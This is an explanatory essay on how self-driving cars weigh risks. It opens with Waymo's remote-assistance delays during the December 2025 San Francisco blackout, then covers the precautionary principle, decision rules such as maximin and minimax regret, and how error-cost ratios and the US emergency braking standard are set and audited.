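On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car sent remote assistance a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company had set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new. The checks had worked in smaller outages.

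The timeline below combines Waymo's 2026 filing with the California Public Utilities Commission and city records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The mayor's message comes from *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), a *San Francisco Chronicle* story reprinted by Mass Transit.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark |
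| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to its depots because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for an address near 7th Street; a stalled Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
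| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo blocks one of their vehicles |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about the blocked fire truck |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about stuck cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Over the day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit traffic signals.

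The figure of 1,593 is the number of stops. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is almost twice as many as were in the area, so some cars must have stopped more than once, as The Voice points out. Waymo says the total also includes stops that dark signals didn't cause, such as stops for congestion, erratic drivers and ordinary events like waiting behind another stationary vehicle.

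The sources differ slightly on how many cars people had to retrieve. SFCTA counts at least 63 manual retrievals. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two. City records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, and SFMTA thinks that is an undercount because emergency staff had more urgent work to do than record incidents.

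In addition to the queue for remote assistance, there was a wait on Waymo's telephone hotline. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Stalled Waymos also blocked public transit vehicles in seven reported incidents, one of which delayed a vehicle by 41 minutes.

SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It acknowledges that the harm done by the cars is hard to separate from the harm done by the outage. Emergency dispatchers received about 40% more calls than usual, and the large majority had nothing to do with robotaxis.

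Nobody outside Waymo can work out how well the queue performed. San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, complains that the company has not disclosed the number of requests, the response times or how many cars stalled while waiting for confirmation. It also notes that stops of less than two minutes can cause long traffic jams but are not counted. All seven companies in the Markey investigation refused to disclose how often their cars need help, so the cost of asking is even harder to estimate from public data than the cost of a false alarm.

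### Too few staff, or too many questions?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, described the blackout to Fortune (2025) as an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. In his view, Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo says it suspended service almost an hour after the surge in requests. In the invented queue, a car that asked after 55 minutes would wait more than 27 minutes for an answer.

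Suspending service stops new trips, but cars already on the road still have to reach a depot or a parking place. The city's reports peaked after the suspension, while cars were making these drives through the same dark junctions.

The order in which staff answer requests may matter as well as the number of staff. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If ten cars are stuck behind one at a junction, none of them can move until staff answer the front car. Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and speculates that one might have made these delays worse.

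William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued instead in the *Chronicle* story that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been allowed to go without the human check. The 7,000 crossings give this some support, because the cars evidently could handle dark junctions. But the total doesn't show how many of those crossings followed a human answer, and the cars presumably requested a check at the harder ones. The Taxi Workers Alliance also cites witnesses who reported seeing Waymos drive through dark junctions without stopping. If those reports are accurate, some cars crossed with too little caution while others were stuck.

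### Telling the cars about the outage

Waymo has since built a system that marks regions that have lost power, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. In Bayes' theorem, this context changes the prior odds, which are the odds before the car takes a reading.

Suppose that on an ordinary day, 95 of every 100 signals that look dark to a car have no power, while the other five are working signals that its cameras can't read, perhaps because of glare. The hazard is that the signal is actually red. If the costs are the same as for the stopped car, the 5% probability is well inside the interval of 0.4% to 90%, so the car should ask.

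If a district loses power and dark signals become 100 times as common there, the odds that the signal is working fall from 5:95 to 5:9,500, a probability of about 0.05%. The car should then treat the junction as a four-way stop without asking, even though its cameras, cost table and thresholds haven't changed.

The fleet already had much of this information on the day. Once staff had confirmed several dark signals in a neighbourhood, the next one was very likely dark too. Treating each request separately made staff answer nearly the same question repeatedly while the queue grew.

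The marking has to be accurate, though. If the outage map lags behind repairs and a street stays marked after its power returns, the probability of a working signal goes back to 5% while the software still uses 0.05%. The software could then go from being too cautious to running red lights, even though crossing would have an expected cost of about 50 units, compared with 4 for asking.

Waymo has also set up internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that its staff can react sooner. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, Waymo's incident manager Sam Cooper admitted at a city hearing in March 2026 that "we did not perform well" in communicating with emergency services. Since July 2026, state law has required operators to connect first responders with a person within 30 seconds. This shortens first responders' wait on the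 phone but doesn't limit how long a car may wait for advice.

Both technical fixes in the filing apply only to dark signals, and later stalls had other causes. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm in November 2026, and that Waymo again paused service there. A map of power cuts would not have shown the cars which streets were flooded. A more general fix would detect a sudden rise in similar requests, whatever its cause, and let staff answer once for a whole area.

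### Is a car stopped in a lane in a safe state?

Asking a person seems safe because the self-driving car stands still while it waits. Whether standing still is a proper fallback depends on what counts as a minimal risk condition, the stable state for a car that can't continue.

How a self-driving car handles situations where it needs help affects how engineers classify it. In SAE's levels, a Level 3 system may rely on a person to take over when it asks, while a Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Smith argues that a car belongs at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition while it waits for remote assistance. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably the better label. He has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition, so that not every stop would qualify.

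Companies told the Markey investigation that their cars are often designed to pull over if they can't reach remote staff in time. The report objects that this assumes a car can reach the roadside without help. In the blackout, Waymo's cars could still reach staff, but slowly, and some waited at the junction. A fallback triggered by a lost connection may not help with a long queue, so a car also needs a time limit on waiting.

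Waymo defends the wait as a way to avoid entering a junction when it isn't appropriate. That is reasonable for a single car that gets a quick answer, since a driver who hesitates for ten seconds at a dark signal does little harm. The stop does much more harm when it lasts several minutes, when other stalled cars fill the alternative routes, or when a fire truck needs the lane.

A rule against ever stopping in a lane would force a car with a failed sensor or damaged steering to keep moving even when that is unsafe. A better rule would depend on what the car can still do. A car with working sensors and brakes that can't reliably read a traffic signal can often turn right or pull over before it reaches the junction, while a car that can no longer steer has to stop where it is.

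Pulling over also makes asking more reasonable. If waiting costs half a unit a minute at the kerb instead of three in a traffic lane, a question with a 15-minute wait costs 8.5 units instead of 46. With that wait, the stopped car in the invented example should ask at the kerb when p is between about 0.9% and 79%, but should not ask at all in a traffic lane.

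## Is "better safe than sorry" a usable rule when the odds are unknown?

Every threshold so far depends on p, the probability of a hazard. On the first foggy night with a new sensor, nobody has the records needed to estimate it. The car's engineers may be sure that driving past a faint shape could kill someone, but have no good reason to put the probability at 1% rather than 0.01%. On an empty road, the car should brake if the probability is 1% and drive on if it is 0.01%.

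Decision theorists use "uncertainty" for cases where people know what could happen but can't reliably estimate the chances, and "ignorance" for cases where people don't know everything that could happen. The best-known advice for such cases is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective measures against serious harm before anyone has shown that the harm is likely.

### Weak, strong and decision-rule versions

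The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, it was partly a response to regulators who had often waited for proof of harm, as with asbestos and lung disease, until it was too late to prevent severe damage. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, counts at least twenty definitions that are incompatible with one another.

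Weak versions of "better safe than sorry" only prevent people from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Under the Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. By the same reasoning, a carmaker couldn't ignore reports that its software misses cyclists just because nobody had yet found the cause. Few people would object to this, but it leaves open what the carmaker should do.

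Strong versions of the precautionary principle require action. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists drew up in 1998, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, so a robotaxi company would have to show that its cars were safe before they carried passengers. According to the encyclopedia, the proof need not be absolute, since regulators can set a lower standard.

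A decision-rule version of the precautionary principle selects one action from a list. The philosopher Boyer-Kassem (2017) quotes such a rule in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*: if there is a scientifically plausible way for an activity to cause a catastrophe, phase the activity out or restrict it significantly. Braking software needs a decision rule because it must either brake or drive on.

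### Every option carries some risk

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) objects to the strong version of the principle because it "leads in no direction at all", not because it leads in a bad one. Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both, along with every step in between.

One of Sunstein's examples is genetically modified food, which a government might restrict because nobody has proved it safe. But according to a book Sunstein cites, people who eat organic food to avoid the supposed dangers of modified crops may be putting themselves at greater risk. The restriction then threatens health too, so the strong principle both requires and forbids it.

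Sunstein thinks the principle seems usable only because people overlook most of the risks. They pay more attention to dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than to less memorable ones, such as heat waves. They also tend to assume that nature is benign, feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and neglect the side effects of regulation. A designer can make the same mistake by thinking only about the shape in front of a car. Braking then seems safe, even though it could endanger a motorcyclist behind the car or block an ambulance that needs the lane.

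### Counting only well-supported dangers

A natural reply is that the principle applies only to dangers that are serious enough and backed by enough evidence. *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (Steel, 2015) cites *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) among the works that propose a minimum standard of evidence. Such a standard does rule out far-fetched fears. If engineers have good evidence that the faint shape could be a person and none that anyone is following, the rule can recommend braking without also forbidding it.

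But Steel points out that the contradiction returns whenever the precaution's own dangers meet the standard. Suppose a company's rule forbids any action that credible evidence suggests could kill someone. If there is credible evidence of a person ahead and a truck close behind, the rule forbids both driving on and braking. Raising the standard helps only if one danger still meets it and the other doesn't.

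Per Sandin has suggested instead applying the principle to whichever danger is at issue in the context. When a surgeon gives a patient antibiotics before an operation, the danger at issue is infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel rejects this because it gives no reason to leave out a plausible, serious harm. Anyone deciding how surgeons in general should use antibiotics ought to consider resistance.

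Ignoring small risks also gets harder to defend as they accumulate. A fleet that ignored every one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, and took a billion such chances a year, would kill about a thousand people a year. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that a rule for ignoring sufficiently small risks will either ignore risks that matter, even the sure death of a person, or be unusable by people with limited time and information.

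### Peterson's theorem

The philosopher Martin Peterson went further in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), which offers a proof that precaution as a decision rule conflicts with other requirements of good decision-making. Peterson divides outcomes into fatal ones, meaning those bad enough to call for precaution, and nonfatal ones. The boundary between them may be vague. The proof requires knowing which outcomes are more likely than others, but not their exact probabilities.

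The more powerful of Peterson's two theorems, as Boyer-Kassem sets it out, uses four conditions:

- **Precaution:** Suppose two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, neither of them negligibly unlikely. If one option is sufficiently more likely to do so, the other option is better.
- **Trade-offs:** If a worse nonfatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better one, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome makes up for this exactly. Peterson calls this condition "Archimedes".
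- **Dominance:** If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, the other option isn't better.
- **Total order:** Any two options can be compared, and the ranking never goes round in a circle.

The four can't all be true. To see why, suppose a robotaxi has four possible routes, and precaution applies once the chance of a death per trip rises by one in a million. Route A is slow. Route B adds 0.4 in a million to the chance of a death, but it is more likely to get the passenger there on time, by just enough to make it as good as A. Going from B to C, and from C to D, adds the same risk again and improves the chance of arriving on time just enough to offset it.

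Each route is exactly as good as the one before, so by the total order D is exactly as good as A. But D's chance of killing someone is 1.2 in a million higher than A's, so by the precaution condition A is better than D, which contradicts the first conclusion.

This sketch follows a later version of the proof that doesn't use dominance, from *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018). The proof relies mostly on the trade-off condition, which lets a designer repeatedly accept small increases in fatal risk in exchange for convenience. The precaution condition forbids the total risk that results.

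### Is the theorem a fair test?

Peterson concludes that the precaution condition is the one to give up. Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic but objects to the premises. Peterson answers these objections in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and Boyer-Kassem responds in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

One objection is that Peterson's conditions require comparing the possible outcomes of each option, and nobody can list those outcomes in many of the cases where people most want precaution. Boyer-Kassem's examples, from a paper by Stirling and Gee, include the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. Peterson replies that the theorem assumes nothing about what the decision-maker knows, only that someone with more information could rank the outcomes. Boyer-Kassem accepts this for likelihoods but not for values, because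 some outcomes may remain impossible to compare however much anyone learns.

Boyer-Kassem also objects that the trade-off condition contradicts the belief of precaution's supporters that some outcomes are too bad for ordinary benefits to outweigh. Peterson concedes that the idea behind the condition conflicts with the precautionary principle. Boyer-Kassem concludes that the theorem shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis, and that one can reject the trade-off condition without being incoherent.

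That is a good defence for anyone who accepts no trade-offs, but few people hold that view. People who drive to a restaurant accept some risk of a crash for the sake of a meal, and anyone who puts cars on public roads has to accept trade-offs too. Stefánsson finds the absolute view too implausible to discuss seriously and observes that most defenders of precaution as a decision rule also reject it.

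The remaining objection is that Peterson's precaution condition compares options only by their most likely fatal outcome. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leaking nuclear plant with two possible repair plans. Suppose the first plan has a 10% chance of killing the repair team, all from one scenario, while the second could kill the team in any of five separate scenarios, each with a probability of about 4%. Peterson's condition compares 10% with 4% and favours the second plan, although its total risk is about 20%.

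Stefánsson answers that scenarios with identical results should count as one, which gives the right choice. This answer is less convincing if the five scenarios lead to different disasters, some worse than others. Stefánsson therefore limits the condition to choices where each option has only one possible fatal outcome. The narrower condition is still a problem for a general principle, which can't be right if it gives wrong answers in simple cases.

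### Small risks that add up

To avoid forbidding everything, a supporter of precaution has to ignore some risks. Stefánsson considers two ways of doing this and proves that each has a drawback.

A designer can ignore small differences in fatal risk between two options, but this can make the designer's preferences circular. Peterson's trade-off condition assumed that each gain in convenience exactly balanced the added risk, and Steel objected that nobody can judge such an exact balance without numbers. Stefánsson proves that the problem remains even if each gain only has to be at least enough to make up for the added risk. With the four routes, the designer then finds B at least as good as A, C at least as good as B, and D at least as good as C, but prefers A to D. Software that compared the routes in pairs could keep switching between them without settling on one.

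Alternatively, the designer can accept any option whose fatal risk is below a fixed limit. This avoids the circle, but decisions about the parts can then contradict the decision about the whole. Suppose a regulator bans anything with more than a 1% chance of causing an environmental catastrophe, and considers ten farm chemicals that each carry an independent risk of 0.2%. Each chemical passes, but the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 2%, so the ten together fail the same test.

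Stefánsson notes that the regulator couldn't safely judge each chemical as a farmer applied to use it. The regulator would have to consider together every chemical that anyone might ever want to use, which is impossible. A car company that approved software changes one at a time against a fixed limit would have the same problem. Comparing expected costs largely avoids this problem, because every risk counts in proportion to its size, so ten small risks count about ten times as much as one.

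Neither result applies to complete ignorance, where people can't even say which outcomes are more likely. Stefánsson believes people are almost never in that position. The engineers in the fog example aren't, since they know that most faint shapes on roads are harmless.

### When values can't be compared

*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) extends the theorem to values that can't be compared, which Boyer-Kassem doubted anyone could do. The proof assumes only that a decision-maker can pick out at least one acceptable option from any list, even without ranking the options. It also allows for pairs of events where nobody can tell which is more likely.

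Stewart replaces Peterson's trade-off condition with a weaker one. It requires at least one case in which two options have the same possible outcomes, only one of those outcomes is catastrophic, and the option that is sufficiently more likely to lead to it is still acceptable. The precaution condition makes that option unacceptable, so the two conditions directly contradict each other. Stewart points out that this argument requires neither dominance nor a complete ranking.

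The proof is short because the new condition is close to a denial of the precaution condition. Someone who thinks no such pair exists won't be persuaded, but the proof does show that calling values incomparable doesn't avoid the result. Stefánsson makes a related point about freedom and pleasure, which may be hard to compare. There may be no answer to whether a life with more freedom is better than one with more pleasure, yet a life with enormous pleasure and slightly less freedom can still be at least as good as a life with little of either.

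Stewart also generalizes Peterson's other theorem, about a cruder rule based only on the total probability of a fatal outcome. Suppose one plan has a 0.9% chance of killing one person and a 0.1% chance of killing ten, while another has a 0.1% chance of killing one and a 0.9% chance of killing ten. Both have a 1% chance of a fatal outcome, so the rule ranks them equally. But almost everyone would agree that making the worse disaster less likely is an improvement. Supporters of precaution can escape this theorem more easily, by considering how bad each disaster would be.

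Peterson proposes applying precaution to beliefs instead of actions. *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* describes this version, which includes a preference for false positives. A regulator would rather wrongly believe that a substance is harmful than wrongly believe that it is safe. For a driving system, this preference brings back the problem of modules that each exaggerate the odds of danger.

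### When should the worst case decide?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower rule in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). It starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin requires only a ranking of the outcomes, not their probabilities.

Maximin is hard to defend as a rule for every choice. The economist John Harsanyi argued against it in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a critique of the philosopher John Rawls. In Harsanyi's example, someone with a tedious, badly paid job in New York is offered a much better one in Chicago, but would have to fly there. The plane might crash, and nothing as bad is likely to happen to someone who stays at home. Maximin therefore requires turning down the job, however small the chance of a crash, and following it consistently would make it hard even to cross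 a street.

Gardiner avoids this by using maximin only when four conditions hold, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or any estimate would be extremely unreliable.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic.

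Harsanyi's traveller fails two of the four conditions, because airlines' safety records give good estimates of the odds and the better job matters a great deal. The car in the fog can meet all four when the road behind it is empty, because braking then causes a delay that nobody will care much about, a loss of at most 10 units, while driving on might kill someone.

Steel objects that the conditions make the choice too easy. If a precaution requires almost no sacrifice and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, almost any sensible rule will recommend it. Real environmental policy involves hard trade-offs, and the four conditions don't help us decide what to do when they are no longer fully met. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also questions whether Gardiner's rule captures what people mean by precaution, and argues that a few practices from navigation capture it better.

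The triviality objection matters less for a machine. A legislator doesn't need a philosopher's rule to take a precaution that has no downside, but software takes one only if someone has programmed or trained it to do so. A car also encounters many more of these easy cases than a legislature does. But Steel is right that the rule stops working once braking has a serious downside.

### A precaution that passes its own test

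Steel's alternative begins with the weak principle that uncertainty shouldn't be a reason for inaction against serious threats. People then specify three things for each case: how much evidence is required, how bad the harm must be, and what precaution to take. The precaution must be proportional to the threat, and Steel defines proportionality by two requirements.

Consistency means that a version of the precautionary principle can't justify a precaution it would also recommend against. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

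This answers Sunstein directly. The rule "if an action might kill someone, avoid it" recommends stopping for a shape in the road. If a stopped car might also kill someone, the rule fails because it recommends against stopping too. The designers could require more evidence, such as a warning from two independent sensors. If both sensors report something ahead and neither reports anyone behind, the stricter rule recommends stopping and doesn't recommend against it. Efficiency then favours gentle braking over hard braking if both would keep the car clear of the obstacle.

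The encyclopedia describes Steel's procedure for choosing a version of the rule. People first set a safety target, then use the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice. This prevents a company from demanding so much evidence that the rule never applies.

Requiring consistency also limits what Steel's principle can justify. If two sensors report a person ahead and two others report a truck behind, there may be no standard of evidence that one danger meets and the other doesn't, and then the principle can't justify stopping. Steel accepts that if no version of the principle can consistently recommend an action, such as a preemptive war, then precaution is no argument for it.

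### Three rules for one choice

Supporters of precaution have also disagreed about which formal rule expresses it. Some favour maximin, while others favour minimax regret. An action's regret is how much worse its outcome is than the best one possible in the same circumstances, and minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret is smallest.

The encyclopedia compares maximin and minimax regret using Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. Suppose the lake's death is a loss of 12 units and the treatment's side effects are a loss of 5. If treatment fails, the total loss is 17 units, while the worst loss from doing nothing is 12, so the maximin choice is to do nothing. But the largest regret is 5 units with treatment and 7 without, so the minimax regret choice is to treat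 the lake. Both rules could be called precautionary, but they lead to opposite decisions.

The next table applies these rules to the faint shape, using the costs from the running example and a new, invented case in which a heavy truck is close behind on an icy road. The engineers can't give a single value for p but are confident it is between 0.1% and 1%.

| Behind the car | Action | Cost if hazard | Cost if no hazard | Largest regret | Expected cost over the range |
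|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Brake | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 to 2.1 |
| Nobody | Drive on | 1,000 | 0 | 990 | 1 to 10 |
| A car | Brake | 48 | 40 | 40 | 40.0 to 40.1 |
| A car | Drive on | 1,000 | 0 | 952 | 1 to 10 |
| A truck, on ice | Brake | 600 | 500 | 500 | 500 to 501 |
| A truck, on ice | Drive on | 1,000 | 0 | 400 | 1 to 10 |

Under maximin, the vehicle brakes in all three situations, because the worst-case cost of driving on is always higher than that of braking. Under minimax regret, it brakes unless a truck is behind it. If it minimises expected cost, it drives on when a car or a truck is behind it, for every value of p in the range. On the empty road, the choice depends on p, because the threshold of 0.2% lies inside the range.

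Maximin and minimax regret don't use probabilities, but in this table each leads to the same action as minimizing expected cost with a particular value of p. For maximin, that is the action a car would take if the hazard were certain. For minimax regret, it is the action a car would take if the hazard had a 50% chance of being real, which is always the case with two actions and two possible states of the world. Both assumptions are very pessimistic for a shape that the engineers believe is harmless at least 99 times in 100.

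Another odd feature of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones, even if the new option isn't chosen. Suppose the car with the truck behind it could also swerve onto the verge, at a cost of 100 units if the hazard is real and 900 if it isn't. The largest regrets are now 900 for driving on, 500 for braking and 900 for swerving, so the rule switches from driving on to braking.

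### Using a range of probabilities

When the range of probabilities includes the threshold, expected cost alone doesn't determine which option to choose. Stewart describes a two-stage rule from the literature on imprecise probabilities. The system first keeps every option that has the lowest expected cost for at least one probability in the range. It then chooses the remaining option whose highest expected cost over the range is lowest.

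On the empty road, both actions pass the first stage. Braking would cause an average loss of at most about 2.1 units, while driving on could cause a loss of up to 10, so the car brakes. With a car or truck behind, only driving on passes. Precaution therefore affects the choice only when the evidence about p leaves more than one option.

If the engineers can name a single probability, the rule is the same as minimizing expected cost. If they can't rule out any probability from 0% to 100%, it leads to braking in all three situations, just as maximin does. Between these extremes, the choice depends on the highest probability they can't rule out. With a car behind, the rule switches to braking once that probability exceeds 4.0%. With the truck behind, it switches at about 56%.

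This makes the method open to abuse, because an engineer who wants the car to brake can widen the range. But an upper limit is often much easier to defend than an exact figure. We may not know whether one in 300 or one in 3,000 faint shapes in fog is a real obstacle, but a modest number of test drives could show that the rate isn't as high as one in ten.

Bartha and coauthors put avoiding catastrophe first, then use expected utility to choose among the remaining options. Stewart suggests that strong supporters of precaution may prefer this order. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that a better basis for precaution than unknown odds is the idea that worse outcomes deserve extra attention, even when the probabilities are known. On that view, a designer can build caution into the costs and doesn't need a separate rule for uncertainty.

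### When precaution helps

Precaution can guide a choice when one option has a much worse possible outcome than the other and avoiding that outcome requires little sacrifice. For example, a driverless car that meets an unfamiliar object on a quiet street, with nobody behind it, can slow to walking pace. This is reasonable even when the odds are unknown, and maximin, minimax regret and the two-stage rule can all support it.

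But the cost has to be small over all the cases the rule covers. If the fleet braked for all million of its ambiguous shapes, even on empty roads, the total would be about 2 million units, compared with 100,000 for never braking. A rule for unfamiliar objects has a low total cost only if cars rarely meet such objects. If a car meets them all day, its operator soon has enough records to estimate p and no longer needs a rule for unknown odds.

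Precaution gives no guidance when both options can kill. Suppose a car enters dense fog on a motorway that has no hard shoulder. If it stops, a truck may hit it from behind. If it creeps forward, it may hit someone standing beside a crashed vehicle. The worst outcome is a death either way, so maximin can't rank them. Gardiner's conditions aren't met because no option guarantees an acceptable result, and a strong precautionary principle forbids both options.

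Even rough evidence is more useful here than any rule about worst cases. If the two collisions would be equally bad, the engineers only need to know which is more likely. Suppose crash records show that vehicles stopped in fog get hit more often than vehicles driving slowly through it hit someone. The car should then keep moving slowly and leave the motorway at the first exit, even if nobody can say how likely either collision is.

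## Who should set the costs, and how can they be checked?

Crash records could help the engineers in the fog example estimate which collision is more likely, but they wouldn't determine how many needless stops are worth accepting to prevent one injury. In many systems, an engineer makes that choice implicitly by adjusting a threshold until the test drives look right, and the threshold implies a cost ratio.

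Calculating it only requires running the threshold formula backwards. If correct decisions cost nothing:

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (1 − p*) / p*

A braking threshold of 1% implies that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 0.01% implies 9,999 times as bad. Two engineers who favour these thresholds differ by a factor of about a hundred over how many false alarms a prevented miss is worth. They may not realise this, because the thresholds are less than one percentage point apart.

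### Auditing an existing system

An outside auditor can use the same calculation on a system that is already on the road. The auditor collects recorded scenes in which the hazard was doubtful, groups similar ones, and uses later events to work out how often the hazard was real in each group. The car's threshold is the hazard frequency in the groups where it starts to brake, and the auditor can calculate the ratio of error costs from that threshold. The probabilities have to come from actual outcomes rather than the car's own software, because an overconfident detector or safety margins added in a few modules can make the real threshold very different from the official one.

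Comparing ratios across situations is more useful than finding a single ratio. Suppose a car starts to brake at a probability of 0.2% both on an empty road and with another car close behind, which implies a ratio of about 500 in both cases. With the running example's costs, the ratio should fall to about 25 when a car is close behind, so the software probably doesn't account for the traffic behind it. An auditor might also find a ratio of 500 for vehicles ahead and 50 for pedestrians at night. Poor night vision wouldn't justify the difference, because the auditor's probabilities already account for it.

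If few scenes have a probability near the threshold, the auditor can look at the settings the company rejected. A company that rejects a setting that would add 200 false alarms for each extra hazard caught is treating a miss as less than 200 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Putting a price on a death

An audit shows the ratio in use, but someone still has to decide what it should be. US regulators start from the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower that risk by one in 100,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for changes in prices and incomes.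 The 2012 figure was $9.1 million.

A price like this makes an invented cost table easier to criticise. Suppose one real obstacle in 100 is a person, and a collision with a person is fatal one time in ten. Braking for a real obstacle then saves $14,200 on average, counting only deaths. If this saving equals the 990 units in the running example, one unit is about $14. A false alarm then costs about $29 (2 units) on an empty road and about $570 with a car close behind. Passengers can say whether they would pay $29 to avoid a needless jolt, which is probably easier than judging a cost of "2 units".

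The value placed on a life has little effect on the threshold if false alarms do harm mainly by causing fatal rear-end collisions, because a higher value raises the cost of both errors by about the same proportion. It matters more when false alarms mainly waste time, because a higher value then raises mostly the cost of missing a real hazard.

Deaths are also only part of the harm. NHTSA estimates that a pedestrian hit at up to 5 mph has a 75% chance of a minor injury, a 4% chance of a moderate one and a 1% chance of something worse. It also estimates that allowing cars to touch pedestrians at low speed in its braking tests would add 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate ones, three serious ones and one death a year. It values the total at $179.1 million, and a cost table that counted only deaths would leave out more than nine-tenths of that.

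The same is true of the crashes that false alarms cause. When one car rear-ends another at a speed difference of 10 mph, NHTSA estimates a 21.9% chance of a minor injury and a 0.1% chance of a death. It warns that its data on slow rear-end crashes are imprecise. If these estimates are right, the risk of death alone costs $14,200 per crash.

### A limit instead of a price

Designers who don't want to put a number on the harm of an injury can limit the rate of one kind of error and minimise the rate of the other. In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the best way to do this is to act when the likelihood ratio of the evidence is above a cut-off, set so that the first error rate just reaches its limit.

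Such a limit is easy to explain, and testers can check it by counting. But it also implies a cost ratio. The table uses the invented detector from the earlier sections, where one in 10,000 ambiguous shapes is a real obstacle.

| Limit | Real obstacles caught, of 100 | False alarms per million shapes | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss at most 1% of obstacles | 99 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Miss at most 5% of obstacles | 95 | 1,300 | 420 |
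| Flag at most 0.1% of harmless shapes | 94 | 1,000 | 290 |
| Flag at most 0.01% of harmless shapes | 82 | 100 | 15 |

A regulator choosing between limits of 1% and 5% might not realise that the stricter one values a prevented miss 24 times as highly.

The implied ratio also changes with the base rate. If obstacles were ten times as common, the 1% limit would imply a ratio of about 1,000. Using a single limit for all roads therefore means accepting many more false alarms per prevented miss where hazards are rarer, which is hard to justify. Better sensors lower the ratio too, so a limit that suits one generation of sensors may be too lax for the next. If the detector's two bell curves were six standard deviations apart instead of 4.65, meeting the 1% limit would produce only about 120 false alarms per million shapes, and the implied ratio would be about 180.

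### The US braking standard

The 2024 US rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB), Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, mostly sets limits. AEB must operate at up to 90 mph for vehicles ahead and up to 45 mph for pedestrians. In track tests at up to 62 mph, the car must not touch the vehicle ahead or the pedestrian dummy. Carmakers asked for several attempts at each test, for example five passes out of seven, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration refused because the tests already take place in ideal conditions.

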